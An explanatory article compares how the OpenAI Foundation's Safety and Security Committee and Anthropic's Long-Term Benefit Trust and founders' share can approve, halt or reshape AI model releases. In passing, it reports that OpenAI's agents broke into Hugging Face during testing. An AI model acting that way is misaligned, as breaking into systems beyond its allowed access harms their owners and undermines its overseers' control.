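Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that its board might not resolve conflicts among the three interests in the buyers' favor. It also told them that the law protects directors who make informed, disinterested decisions after considering those interests. These disclosures make it harder for an investor to complain later that a costly safety decision came as a surprise.

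The prospectus gives some idea of what such decisions might involve. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a passage warning that Anthropic may discover a model's capabilities only after releasing it, and might then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". CBS News reported a further warning that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. Anthropic also wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

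Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these passages are weak evidence of what Anthropic would do. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought it understated both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also inferred that Anthropic would not slow its development alone. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wanted any broader slowdown to cover the whole industry.

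That position is compatible with the duty to balance. If rivals would release similar models within weeks, a board could reasonably conclude that holding back alone would cost stockholders a lot and do little to protect the public. Every other developer could reason the same way. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

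According to The Standard, Anthropic's directors would remain bound by the duty even if the special share used to elect most of them passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. But the new holder could choose most of the directors, and the duty leaves directors so much discretion that who they are would probably matter more than the duty itself.

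## OpenAI's nonprofit and its power over the board

A charity chooses OpenAI's directors. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its research. In a restructuring completed on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. Both have the same mission.

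The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in the restructuring because they supervise charities. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, here all of humanity. Both agreed not to object after OpenAI made commitments, which the California Attorney General (2025) recorded in a memorandum of understanding with the company. The memorandum is a good guide to how the structure works, since OpenAI has kept several of the underlying documents private.

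### The shares that choose the board

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through Class N common stock, which nobody else holds. As long as it keeps this stock, its board alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, however small the Foundation's financial stake becomes. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the stock. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company, issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, issue other stock that votes in the election of directors.

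According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation can also replace directors at any time. But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that OpenAI Group's charter also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

Investors would find it hard to use their power to remove directors. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the equity, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, about nine in ten of the other shares would have to back it to reach the required two-thirds of all votes. That would be impossible without Microsoft. Even if investors removed a few directors they thought too cautious, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

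### A charity with a stake in profit

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at closing, and Not For Private Gain (2026) put its value at close to $200 billion in September. The Foundation also holds a warrant that will give it more shares if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which would take average growth of about 16.6% a year. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant could bring.

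A nonprofit has no owners, so nobody can take these gains as dividends. But the Foundation has reasons to want OpenAI Group to make money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more its nonprofit will have to spend on philanthropy. The Foundation's first commitment is $25 billion for health and protecting society against the risks of AI. A director who wants to cure diseases therefore has a charitable reason to hope that a release earns a lot.

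Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would lead the Foundation to favor speed when caution would serve the public better. A delay of a few weeks would hardly change a share price measured 15 years later, so the warrant should have little effect on a dispute about one release. The warrant would matter more in a choice between keeping up with rivals and falling behind them for years. OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety decisions might not prevent that influence, because a director could count the Foundation's future grants toward the mission.

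### The committee that can stop a release

The Foundation can stop a model faster through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) than by replacing directors. OpenAI (2024) created the committee to make recommendations to the board, and Altman was then a member. The California memorandum confirms that the committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, and lets it require lesser measures to reduce a risk.

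Those thresholds come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. The memorandum lets the SSC use its own judgment rather than only check whether managers followed the framework, so it can act on a danger the framework missed.

The memorandum's wording is less clear about unreleased models. The committee oversees safety in both the development and deployment of models, and it can require "mitigation measures" up to and including halting a release. The memorandum does not explicitly let it stop a training run, though its right to approve OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security may be broad enough to let it do so. A model can do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing.

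The approval right comes from a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. OpenAI must give the contract to the attorney general, but it has not published the contract or the September 2024 resolution in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore do not know which decisions OpenAI counts as safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain asked, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

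The SSC's chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on OpenAI Group's board. The chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend every meeting of that board as an observer. He must also receive all the information its directors regularly get and anything else they see about AI safety.

### What the attorneys general secured

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had investigated OpenAI's plans for a year and a half. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained largely the same commitments, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The table lists the main oversight commitments and what the public knew about each by autumn 2026, mostly from Not For Private Gain's review.

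| Commitment | What OpenAI agreed to | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | The Foundation gives California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move of headquarters out of the state | No known event had triggered it |
| Regular meetings | Foundation directors are available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and OpenAI Group's senior staff every quarter | Nothing about dates or content |
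| Resources for the nonprofit | OpenAI Group gives the Foundation the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge | OpenAI had not published the services agreement |
| Annual mission report | OpenAI Group reports publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year | No report by September |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, stay off OpenAI Group's board | Kolter, then Paul Christiano from September |

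The 21-day notice gives the attorney general time to investigate or go to court, but he has no veto. The 21 days begin only when the notice includes all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to review the deal at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum has no expiry date, and neither side can end it alone. If the two sides disagree about its terms, a state court in San Francisco decides.

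The resources clause may be the most valuable for safety of these commitments. If the Foundation and OpenAI Group cannot agree on what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The board could demand the Foundation's own access to an unreleased model, or the time of engineers who know how the model works, and OpenAI Group would be contractually required to provide what was reasonable.

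Bonta can also act outside the memorandum. In November 2026 he sued over the Hugging Face attack under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation as a defendant alongside OpenAI Group. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

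### If the committee objects

Suppose OpenAI has a new model that can find unknown security holes in widely used software. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group concludes that the safeguards meet the Preparedness Framework, and Altman approves the release. The SSC thinks the safeguards would fail against a determined attacker and votes to halt the release.

Altman cannot overturn the committee's decision by pointing out that the model passed the thresholds, because the committee's power applies even then. Going to OpenAI Group's board would not help him either, because that board has no authority over a committee of the Foundation, and its directors are not allowed to consider lost revenue in a safety decision.

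If OpenAI Group released the model anyway, it would breach its contract with the Foundation. The Foundation could sue, or replace the directors who had allowed the release. The attorney general could also go to court, because OpenAI agreed in the memorandum that the committee would have this authority. On paper, the committee can therefore overrule the chief executive on a release.

The committee has less protection from the Foundation's own 11-member board, since a board can ordinarily choose and replace the members of its committees. In late 2025 the SSC's members were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, and Christiano has since joined. If nobody has left, three of its five members also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

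Altman could ask his fellow Foundation directors to appoint a more willing committee. If they decide by simple majority, six votes would be enough, and his own would count unless he stepped aside. The memorandum requires the Foundation to give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but not of a change in its members. On membership, it restricts only who can be chair. To replace Kolter as chair, the board would have to choose Christiano, appoint someone new, or move a director off OpenAI Group's board.

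The Foundation has no stockholders who could replace its directors. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reported that the nonprofit's 2016 bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove board members. If the current bylaws are similar, the same six directors could remove Kolter and Christiano from the Foundation altogether, provided they found two others to serve only on its board. An attorney general who thought they had done this for commercial reasons could accuse them of breaching their duty to the mission, but would have to prove their motive. A model released in the meantime might already have caused harm.

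If the directors backed the committee and wanted to dismiss Altman for trying to get around it, they would need the votes of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's nonemployee directors. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 set that threshold, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which relied on an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who was an expert witness for Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could fire the chief executive.

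If OpenAI Group's board consists of the nine people who sit on both boards, Altman is the only employee among them, and removing him would take the votes of six of the other eight. Any three could protect him. The Foundation's board could get around this rule by replacing his defenders on OpenAI Group's board, which would again take six of the Foundation board's 11 votes. OpenAI Group's directors cannot replace them, so Altman is easier to remove through the Foundation than through OpenAI Group's own board.

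### Nine people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the OpenAI Group board, which the Foundation oversees, and critics think this defeats the purpose of having a nonprofit in charge. If the Group's board ignored a warning about a model, most of the people responsible for dismissing that board would be its own members. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* called the two boards virtually identical when the deal closed and described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. Not For Private Gain argued that if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the business, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them would be "effectively meaningless."

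OpenAI responds that the overlap helps the mission and commercial success advance together and avoids "fragmented governance." Two separate boards might indeed spend months disagreeing, and directors who attend OpenAI Group's meetings learn about its products and problems early. But Kolter gets the same information without a vote there, so the Foundation could stay informed with fewer shared directors.

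The mission-only rule also reduces the conflict, because the shared directors must put the mission first on safety questions on both boards. On other subjects, such as lobbying, they must balance the mission against stockholders' interests when they sit on OpenAI Group's board. A director could be loyal to the mission when voting on a release and still let the company lobby against a law that would have made the next release safer.

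Limiting what directors may consider does not remove their personal interests. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, Altman and D'Angelo both hold equity in Cerebras, a chip company with a $20 billion OpenAI contract. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain.

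Ties like these give directors a reason to want OpenAI to grow, which is different from a reason to release a particular dangerous model. D'Angelo's is probably the most troubling, because he was on the SSC in late 2025 and a long halt could reduce OpenAI's need for chips. The memorandum requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but the board decides whether a relationship compromises a director's judgment. Directors who sit on both boards must also take annual training on their separate duties from OpenAI Group's own compliance chief and outside lawyers.

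The other main criticism is that the committee may have no staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the business. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive of its own by September. Taylor testified in Musk's lawsuit that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety."

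The committee has no staff of its own, so it depends on managers to tell it what their tests found. It can ask for more data, and Kolter testified that such requests had delayed some releases. But a part-time director may not know which tests the managers left out. A few full-time specialists who could run their own tests would help a great deal, at a tiny fraction of the Foundation's $130 billion. The memorandum entitles the Foundation to borrow OpenAI Group's employees, who would know the models well but might hesitate to criticize the company they would return to.

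The committee may have help that OpenAI has not disclosed. Publishing the services agreement would show what the Foundation is entitled to, and staffing and spending figures would show what it has received.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline for a second separate director, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the SSC. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and has worked for the US government on testing advanced models. He will keep his government post, where he is to recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

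Christiano is an unlikely choice for a company that wants a compliant director. He has warned of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control over AI, and said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. His technical knowledge also partly answers the complaint about staff, because he is more likely than most directors to notice a missing test.

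The *OpenAI Report Card* dismissed Christiano's appointment as the bare minimum and possibly a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. The California memorandum calls for a "current" Foundation director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which could mean someone who was already a director in 2025, but the critics accepted that Christiano met the requirement. In 2025 Not For Private Gain had itself asked for a new, independent director with relevant expertise, and he fits that description well.

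He still has only one vote. If the SSC has five members and decides by majority, he and Kolter could halt a release only if one of the three directors who also sit on OpenAI Group's board voted with them. On the full board, they would need four more votes to stop their colleagues from replacing them.

### The mission report and the planned listing

OpenAI Group should probably have published its first mission report by 28 October 2026, a year after the restructuring closed. Not For Private Gain found none in September. News coverage up to mid-November does not appear to mention one, though OpenAI could have posted it without attracting attention. The memorandum requires reports "at least annually" but gives no date, so the company might argue it has until the end of the year.

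The report must show progress toward the mission, but nobody outside the company has to check it, and the memorandum does not require it to mention the SSC. OpenAI Group could fill the report with examples of medical research and say nothing about a release that the committee delayed. Not For Private Gain wants the report to explain when the committee has used its powers, what the company tells it about incidents, and how much staff and money it has. Without that information, as Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed".

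OpenAI aims to list its shares in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's Class N rights, and OpenAI Group could not weaken them without the Foundation's approval. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these rights and the SSC's contract would survive.

Issuing new shares would, however, reduce the Foundation's percentage of the ordinary stockholder vote. If its stake fell from 26% to 20%, investors trying to remove a director against its wishes would need about 83% of the other shares instead of 90%. Even 83% would probably be hard to get, since many holders of listed shares do not vote.

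A listing could also make more information public than the mission report does. American securities rules require a company to file its charter, bylaws and important contracts with its prospectus. Those contracts could include the one that gives the SSC its approval right. Investors would want to know how easily a committee of part-time directors could stop the company from selling its best model.

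## Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

Before Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, its investors had to ask who could hold back its best model. The company ended that day valued at $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Its investors cannot outvote the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, or Founder LLC, the co-founders' company, which has a majority on nearly everything else that stockholders decide. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reported that the prospectus called the arrangement new and without direct precedent among public companies.

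### Five classes of stock

Meta and SpaceX give insiders ten votes a share. Anthropic instead attaches special powers to single shares that carry no claim on profits (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | Yes | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total |
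| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Limited matters only |

Anthropic's largest commercial partners hold Class N shares, which have no vote, so they cannot use their stakes to influence one. If a partner sells a Class N share to an unaffiliated buyer, it becomes a Class A share with a vote. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund also holds 846.8 million Class N shares, or roughly 5% of the company, according to Lichtenberg. That stake was worth nearly $90 billion at the first day's close, but it gives the fund's managers no say in Anthropic's elections.

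Class E has no effect on ordinary votes, but it may matter in an override of the trust. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders need the employees' help for an override, and the employees would probably give it through Class E.

The number of votes on the Class F share changes with the number of Class A shares. If Class A holders have 16 billion votes on the record date, the F share carries about 16.06 billion. If Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, that rises to about 17.07 billion. The founders' majority therefore doesn't shrink when the company sells stock, whereas Zuckerberg's shrinks a little each time Meta issues voting shares.

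### The trustees

Anthropic created the trust in 2023. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company said it wanted its directors to balance investors' interests against the public's when its decisions could have consequences far beyond the company. The trust's share of the board grew in stages. In late 2023 it elected one of five directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

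As of late October 2026, four of the trust's five seats were filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Ben Bernanke, who joined in June, is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security.

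Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of these four made a career in it. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That may suit its main job of choosing directors, since people who have run large institutions should be good judges of other executives. The trustees' limited background in AI safety would matter more if the directors disagreed about whether a model was dangerous, because the trustees would have to decide which experts to believe.

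Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. If that is the whole rule, neither the founders nor the investors can choose a trustee, but the other trustees can drop a colleague who annoys them by not re-electing him. The blogger loops (2026) warned in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement could contain further rules about who may serve. When loops wrote in early October, Anthropic had published neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement, which could require the trust to appoint certain kinds of director.

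The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic's share price. OpenAI's Foundation directors have a charitable reason to favor a profitable release, but Anthropic's trustees do not, because the trust's share will never pay a dividend.

No trustee sits on Anthropic's board, so the trust also avoids the overlap that critics object to at OpenAI. The drawback is that the trustees depend on what the directors and managers tell them.

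### What the trust can do

The trust can elect and remove directors for most of the board's authorized seats, so adding seats would not dilute its majority. If Anthropic expanded its board from seven seats to nine, the trust would choose at least five directors.

In October 2026 the trust's directors were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official under Trump. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The charter then gave the chief executive a tie-breaking vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. With the seat empty, the trust's three directors could have opposed a release, the other three could have supported it, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could have broken the tie. His Anthropic shares would probably not have counted as a conflict. Anthropic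 may have changed the tie-break when it listed, but the trust has no majority while one of its seats is empty, whatever the rule.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives the trust and its trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, though they may give advice. The Class T share carries no vote on general matters such as stockholder proposals. The trust also cannot dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit pointed out, although directors it has elected could vote to do so. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee.

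The trust therefore lacks the power that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has to halt a release. Narasimhan and Liddell form the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board, but Reuters mentions no power to stop a model in its account of the committee. Both members are the trust's directors, so the committee should at least give the trust's side of the board an early view of test results.

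Under the charter that applied before the listing, the trust also had a right to advance notice of some actions. loops gives two examples, a transfer of a sufficiently capable model and a transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to speak to their directors, or to replace them, before the deal closes, but it does not let them refuse the deal. "Transfer" probably means handing over the model itself, so selling access to a new model through Anthropic's own service might not require notice.

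The trust's power over a release depends on how many of its own directors agree with it. Suppose the board approved a release by five votes to two, with two of the trust's four directors in favor, and the trustees thought the decision reckless. They would have to find two replacements who understood the issue, remove the two directors, and get the board to vote again. That would probably take weeks, and customers might already have the model by then. If the trust has only four members and decides by simple majority, three trustees would also have to agree to the change.

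Anthropic deliberately gave the trust no direct control over management. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with the company while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim. OpenAI's nonprofit board had just fired Sam Altman and lost the fight that followed. Hadfield thought something similar could still happen at Anthropic, because whoever chooses a majority of the board can choose directors willing to dismiss the chief executive.

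### Seven votes behind one share

Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Tom Brown. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides. Any four can direct 50.1% of the general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* noted. If the Amodeis vote together, they need two of the other five for a majority. Some decisions require a larger majority, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Benjamin Mann, who according to the prospectus is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

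The founders also own ordinary Class A shares, which they can vote as they please. Financial Express listed each founder's holding on 30 September 2026. The seven holdings total about 1.70 billion shares, including some stock options and other awards. Anthropic has about 16.9 billion shares in all, judging by the size of the Public Benefit Fund, so the founders own about 10% of the company. If the fund held all the Class N stock, they would own about 10.6% of Class A.

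Adding 10.6% to 50.1% gives about 61%, which looks almost identical to Zuckerberg's share of the votes at Meta. But all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the votes, so each percentage point of Class A is worth about half a point of the total. If a is the founders' fraction of Class A, their combined percentage of the general vote is:

V = 50.1 + 49.9a

With a = 0.106, V is about 55.4%. Amazon, Google and other partners also hold Class N shares, which makes the voting class smaller and the founders' share of it larger. If a third of Anthropic's stock were Class N, V would be about 57.6%. The founders' unexercised options lower V slightly. A reasonable estimate is therefore 55% to 58%, which applies only when all seven founders vote the same way.

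The extra five or more percentage points rarely matter, because 50.1% already wins an ordinary vote. They would matter in a vote that needed more than a simple majority, or if the founders disagreed.

If no majority forms inside Founder LLC, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders, provided enough of them take part. Suppose three founders support a merger, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders vote 70% against. The F share then casts 70% of its votes against. Class A contributes 34.9 points to the opposition and the F share 35.1, so the merger fails by 70 to 30, just as it would without the F share. Public investors decide the matter, and the founders' own Class A shares count like anyone else's.

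Seven people voting yes or no can tie only if someone abstains or is absent. The copying rule will matter more after one of them leaves, since six members can split three against three. The rule gives the founders a reason to settle disagreements in private, because a public split lets the investors whom the share was meant to outvote decide.

The founders' votes depend very little on how much of Anthropic they own. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% and still keep a say over the controlling share. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still direct 50.1% of the general vote. By comparison, Zuckerberg needs to own about 9.1% of Meta to keep his voting majority under its present structure.

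### Who decides what

The founders and the trust mostly hold power over different things. The table covers the case where all seven board seats are full, the trust's four directors agree with one another, and at least four founders agree with one another.

| Decision | Who can decide it |
|---|---|
| Releasing or withholding a model | Management, unless the trust's directors order otherwise |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The trust's directors |
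| Four board seats | The trust |
| Three board seats | The founders |
| Stockholder proposals | The founders |
| Selling the company in a merger | Needs both, so either can block it |

The fifth row matters less than it may seem to, because stockholder proposals at American companies are usually requests that the board may decline. A merger needs approval from the board and then from the stockholders, so the founders and the trust's directors could each refuse a buyer the other liked.

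The trust makes Anthropic a controlled company, so Anthropic may put people who are not independent on the committee that nominates directors. Under this rule, which was meant for companies with a dominant owner, it has put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee. This probably has little effect on the trust's seats, but it gives the founders a say in the nominees for the other three seats, which the founders' votes would decide anyway.

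### A four-to-three vote against a release

Suppose Anthropic has a model that can break into widely used software, and the managers want to sell access with safeguards that outside testers consider weak. The trust has filled all its board seats. The four directors it chose vote to hold the model back, and the other three, including both Amodeis, vote to release it.

The four directors have a majority, so there is no tie for Dario Amodei to break, and their order binds him as chief executive. If he released the model anyway, they could dismiss him, unless the charter contains a special protection like Musk's at SpaceX.

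The founders' 50.1% does not help them much at this point. Stockholders cannot order a release. They could remove the directors the trust chose only for cause, which generally means serious misconduct and would not cover a good-faith vote to delay a product. Replacing the three directors the founders choose would change nothing, because those three already agree with them.

The founders could sue as stockholders, but they would very likely lose because of the safe harbor for directors of public benefit corporations. They could also try to override the trust with the employees' support, though that would take time and be public.

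Persuasion would be far easier, because the founders need only one of the four directors to change his mind. They know more about the model than any outside director does, and they could offer new safeguards, a smaller group of customers or a further round of tests. Any of these might be a good reason to reconsider or a way to wear a director down, and a director with another full-time job might find it hard to tell which. The trustees could support him by making clear that they would reappoint him.

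If persuasion failed, the founders could threaten to resign. Altman's dismissal in 2023 showed how much a company can depend on its executives and staff, and Anthropic's founders include its chief executive, its president and several of its senior scientists. But if they resigned together, they would lose day-to-day control of the company, and the Class F share lapses some time after fewer than three eligible founders remain. They would also have to explain to employees who joined for the mission that they were leaving over a safety precaution.

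Such a vote might never happen, because the managers may not have to bring the release to the board. A founder who expected to lose four to three would have a reason to call the release a limited test that did not need a vote.

The founders could be right. If the trust's directors had misread the tests, or were too cautious about a model that would mainly help defenders, the four-to-three vote would delay something useful, and nobody could appeal it. The trust prevents the founders from quickly overruling a cautious board, whichever side is right.

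### Why the founders kept the votes

The prospectus justifies the F share by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It warns that their decisions might conflict with investors' short-, medium- or long-term financial interests, as Reuters reported in September. It also says the structure would make it harder to complete an unwanted merger or vote out directors.

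At the opening bell, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Investors who disliked a long delay could sell their shares but could not vote for directors who would end it.

The trust already gives much of this protection. Without the F share, hostile investors could have won at most three of the seven seats, and the trust's directors could have outvoted them. The F share adds control over those three seats and over stockholder proposals. It probably also helps protect the trust itself, because investors with the general vote might have used it to help dismantle the trust. They now can't do so without the founders' consent, but the trust is more exposed to the founders, who hold that part of the power instead.

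Anthropic's structure also divides voting power among seven people, whereas Musk holds that power alone at SpaceX. Dario Amodei still does not need a vote to run Anthropic from day to day.

The NDTV opinion column *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* argued that seven like-minded people are a weak check on one another. Former employees told the columnist that it was hard to contradict the prevailing view of existential risk inside the company. The founders have stayed together for more than five years since leaving OpenAI, which could mean that they handle disagreements well or that they rarely disagree about anything important. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Founder LLC's members can settle their differences in private.

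The column also put each founder's stake at about $20 billion. The pledge to give away 80% would leave each with about $4 billion, a smaller but still large financial incentive. A founder who plans to give the other $16 billion to good causes also has a reason to want it to grow, as the OpenAI Foundation's directors do with their charity's stake.

Critics and the company agree that the F share depends on trust in seven particular people. Protos complained that public shareholders must take the founders' fitness on faith because their votes cannot change it. That is true of the stockholder vote, but the trustees elect the board majority. If the founders turned out to be poor stewards, the trustees could still elect directors willing to dismiss Dario Amodei, though investors could not force the trustees to do so.

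## How each structure can be changed or undone

A restraint on a company's leaders lasts only if they cannot remove it on their own. Anthropic's trustees, for example, can elect directors who would dismiss the chief executive, but that power is of little use if the founders can abolish the trust first.

Under Delaware law, the board proposes a charter amendment, and a majority of the voting stock must approve it. If the amendment would take away one class's special rights, that class must also approve it in a separate vote. The holder of a special share can therefore normally block an amendment that would cancel the share. But contracts and trust agreements can provide other ways to end these rights, and some shares expire under their own terms.

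| Change | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Ending the ten-vote shares at Meta | Zuckerberg |
| Ending the ten-vote shares at SpaceX | Musk |
| Ending the OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint directors | The Foundation's board, after 21 days' notice to California's attorney general |
| Ending the trust's powers at Anthropic | The trustees and a large majority of stockholders, or a large enough group without the trustees |
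| Ending the founders' share at Anthropic | The founders, unless at least five of the seven leave |

### When a founder dies or leaves

Some companies with dual-class stock have a sunset clause, which ends insiders' extra votes on a set date or after a set event. Meta's extra votes have no end date. Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares generally become one-vote shares if he sells them. Meta has warned investors in its annual reports that he would keep the same voting power if his employment ended, and that on his death his shares would go to people or entities he had designated. The recipients could keep the ten votes per share if they received the shares through a transfer exempt from conversion under the charter, such as one to a family trust.

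Zuckerberg is 42, so his control could last for decades and then pass to people who have never run the company. Arguments for founder control that rely on his abilities would not apply to them.

Meta once came close to adopting a sunset. In 2016 the company, then called Facebook, planned to issue non-voting stock. A committee of its directors got Zuckerberg to agree that his shares would lose their extra votes if he left the company's leadership. Stockholders sued over the plan, and Facebook dropped both the plan and the sunset in September 2017, days before the trial.

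Musk's votes at SpaceX also come with his shares, so he could resign as chief executive and still elect most of the board. He would probably forfeit his unearned shares, since such awards usually depend on continued service, but he would have a majority of the votes without them. The main terms of the Class B stock appear to include no end date. His heirs would have ten votes a share only if SpaceX's charter exempts transfers to them from conversion.

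### How xAI dropped its public benefit status

Musk formed xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. By 9 May 2024 it had given up that status without announcing the change. The public found out about 15 months later, in August 2025, when CNBC reported on the company's Nevada records. For most of that time, Musk had been suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission.

xAI could do this quietly because it was private and its investors had no duty to publicize the decision. A listed company must send its stockholders a proxy statement before such a vote and report a charter amendment to the Securities and Exchange Commission within days. Anthropic could still drop its PBC status, but it could not hide the fact for a year.

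Delaware has also made public benefit corporation status easier to drop. Dropping it once required approval from two-thirds of the stock, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough unless the charter requires more. Anthropic's founders could reach that majority with their 50.1%, but the board would have to propose the change first, and the trust elects most of the board. The trust therefore provides much of the protection for Anthropic's public benefit duty.

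### OpenAI's three forms

OpenAI has had three legal forms. It was a pure nonprofit from 2015 until 2019, when it set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. For example, if a $1 billion investment returned $300 billion, the investor would keep $100 billion and the nonprofit would receive $200 billion.

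This arrangement became an obstacle to raising money. According to press reports, the investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could ask for it back if the company did not restructure within two years. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the capped-profit company into a PBC with ordinary stock. The PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would own some of its shares and spend the proceeds on charity. The nonprofit would have become rich but lost control of OpenAI.

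Musk was already suing, and Meta, a competitor, had asked California's attorney general to block the conversion. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and several Nobel laureates signed the open letter that started Not For Private Gain's campaign. They argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, because control was its means of serving the mission. If the nonprofit sold control, it could fund hospitals with the money, but it could no longer stop OpenAI from building something dangerous.

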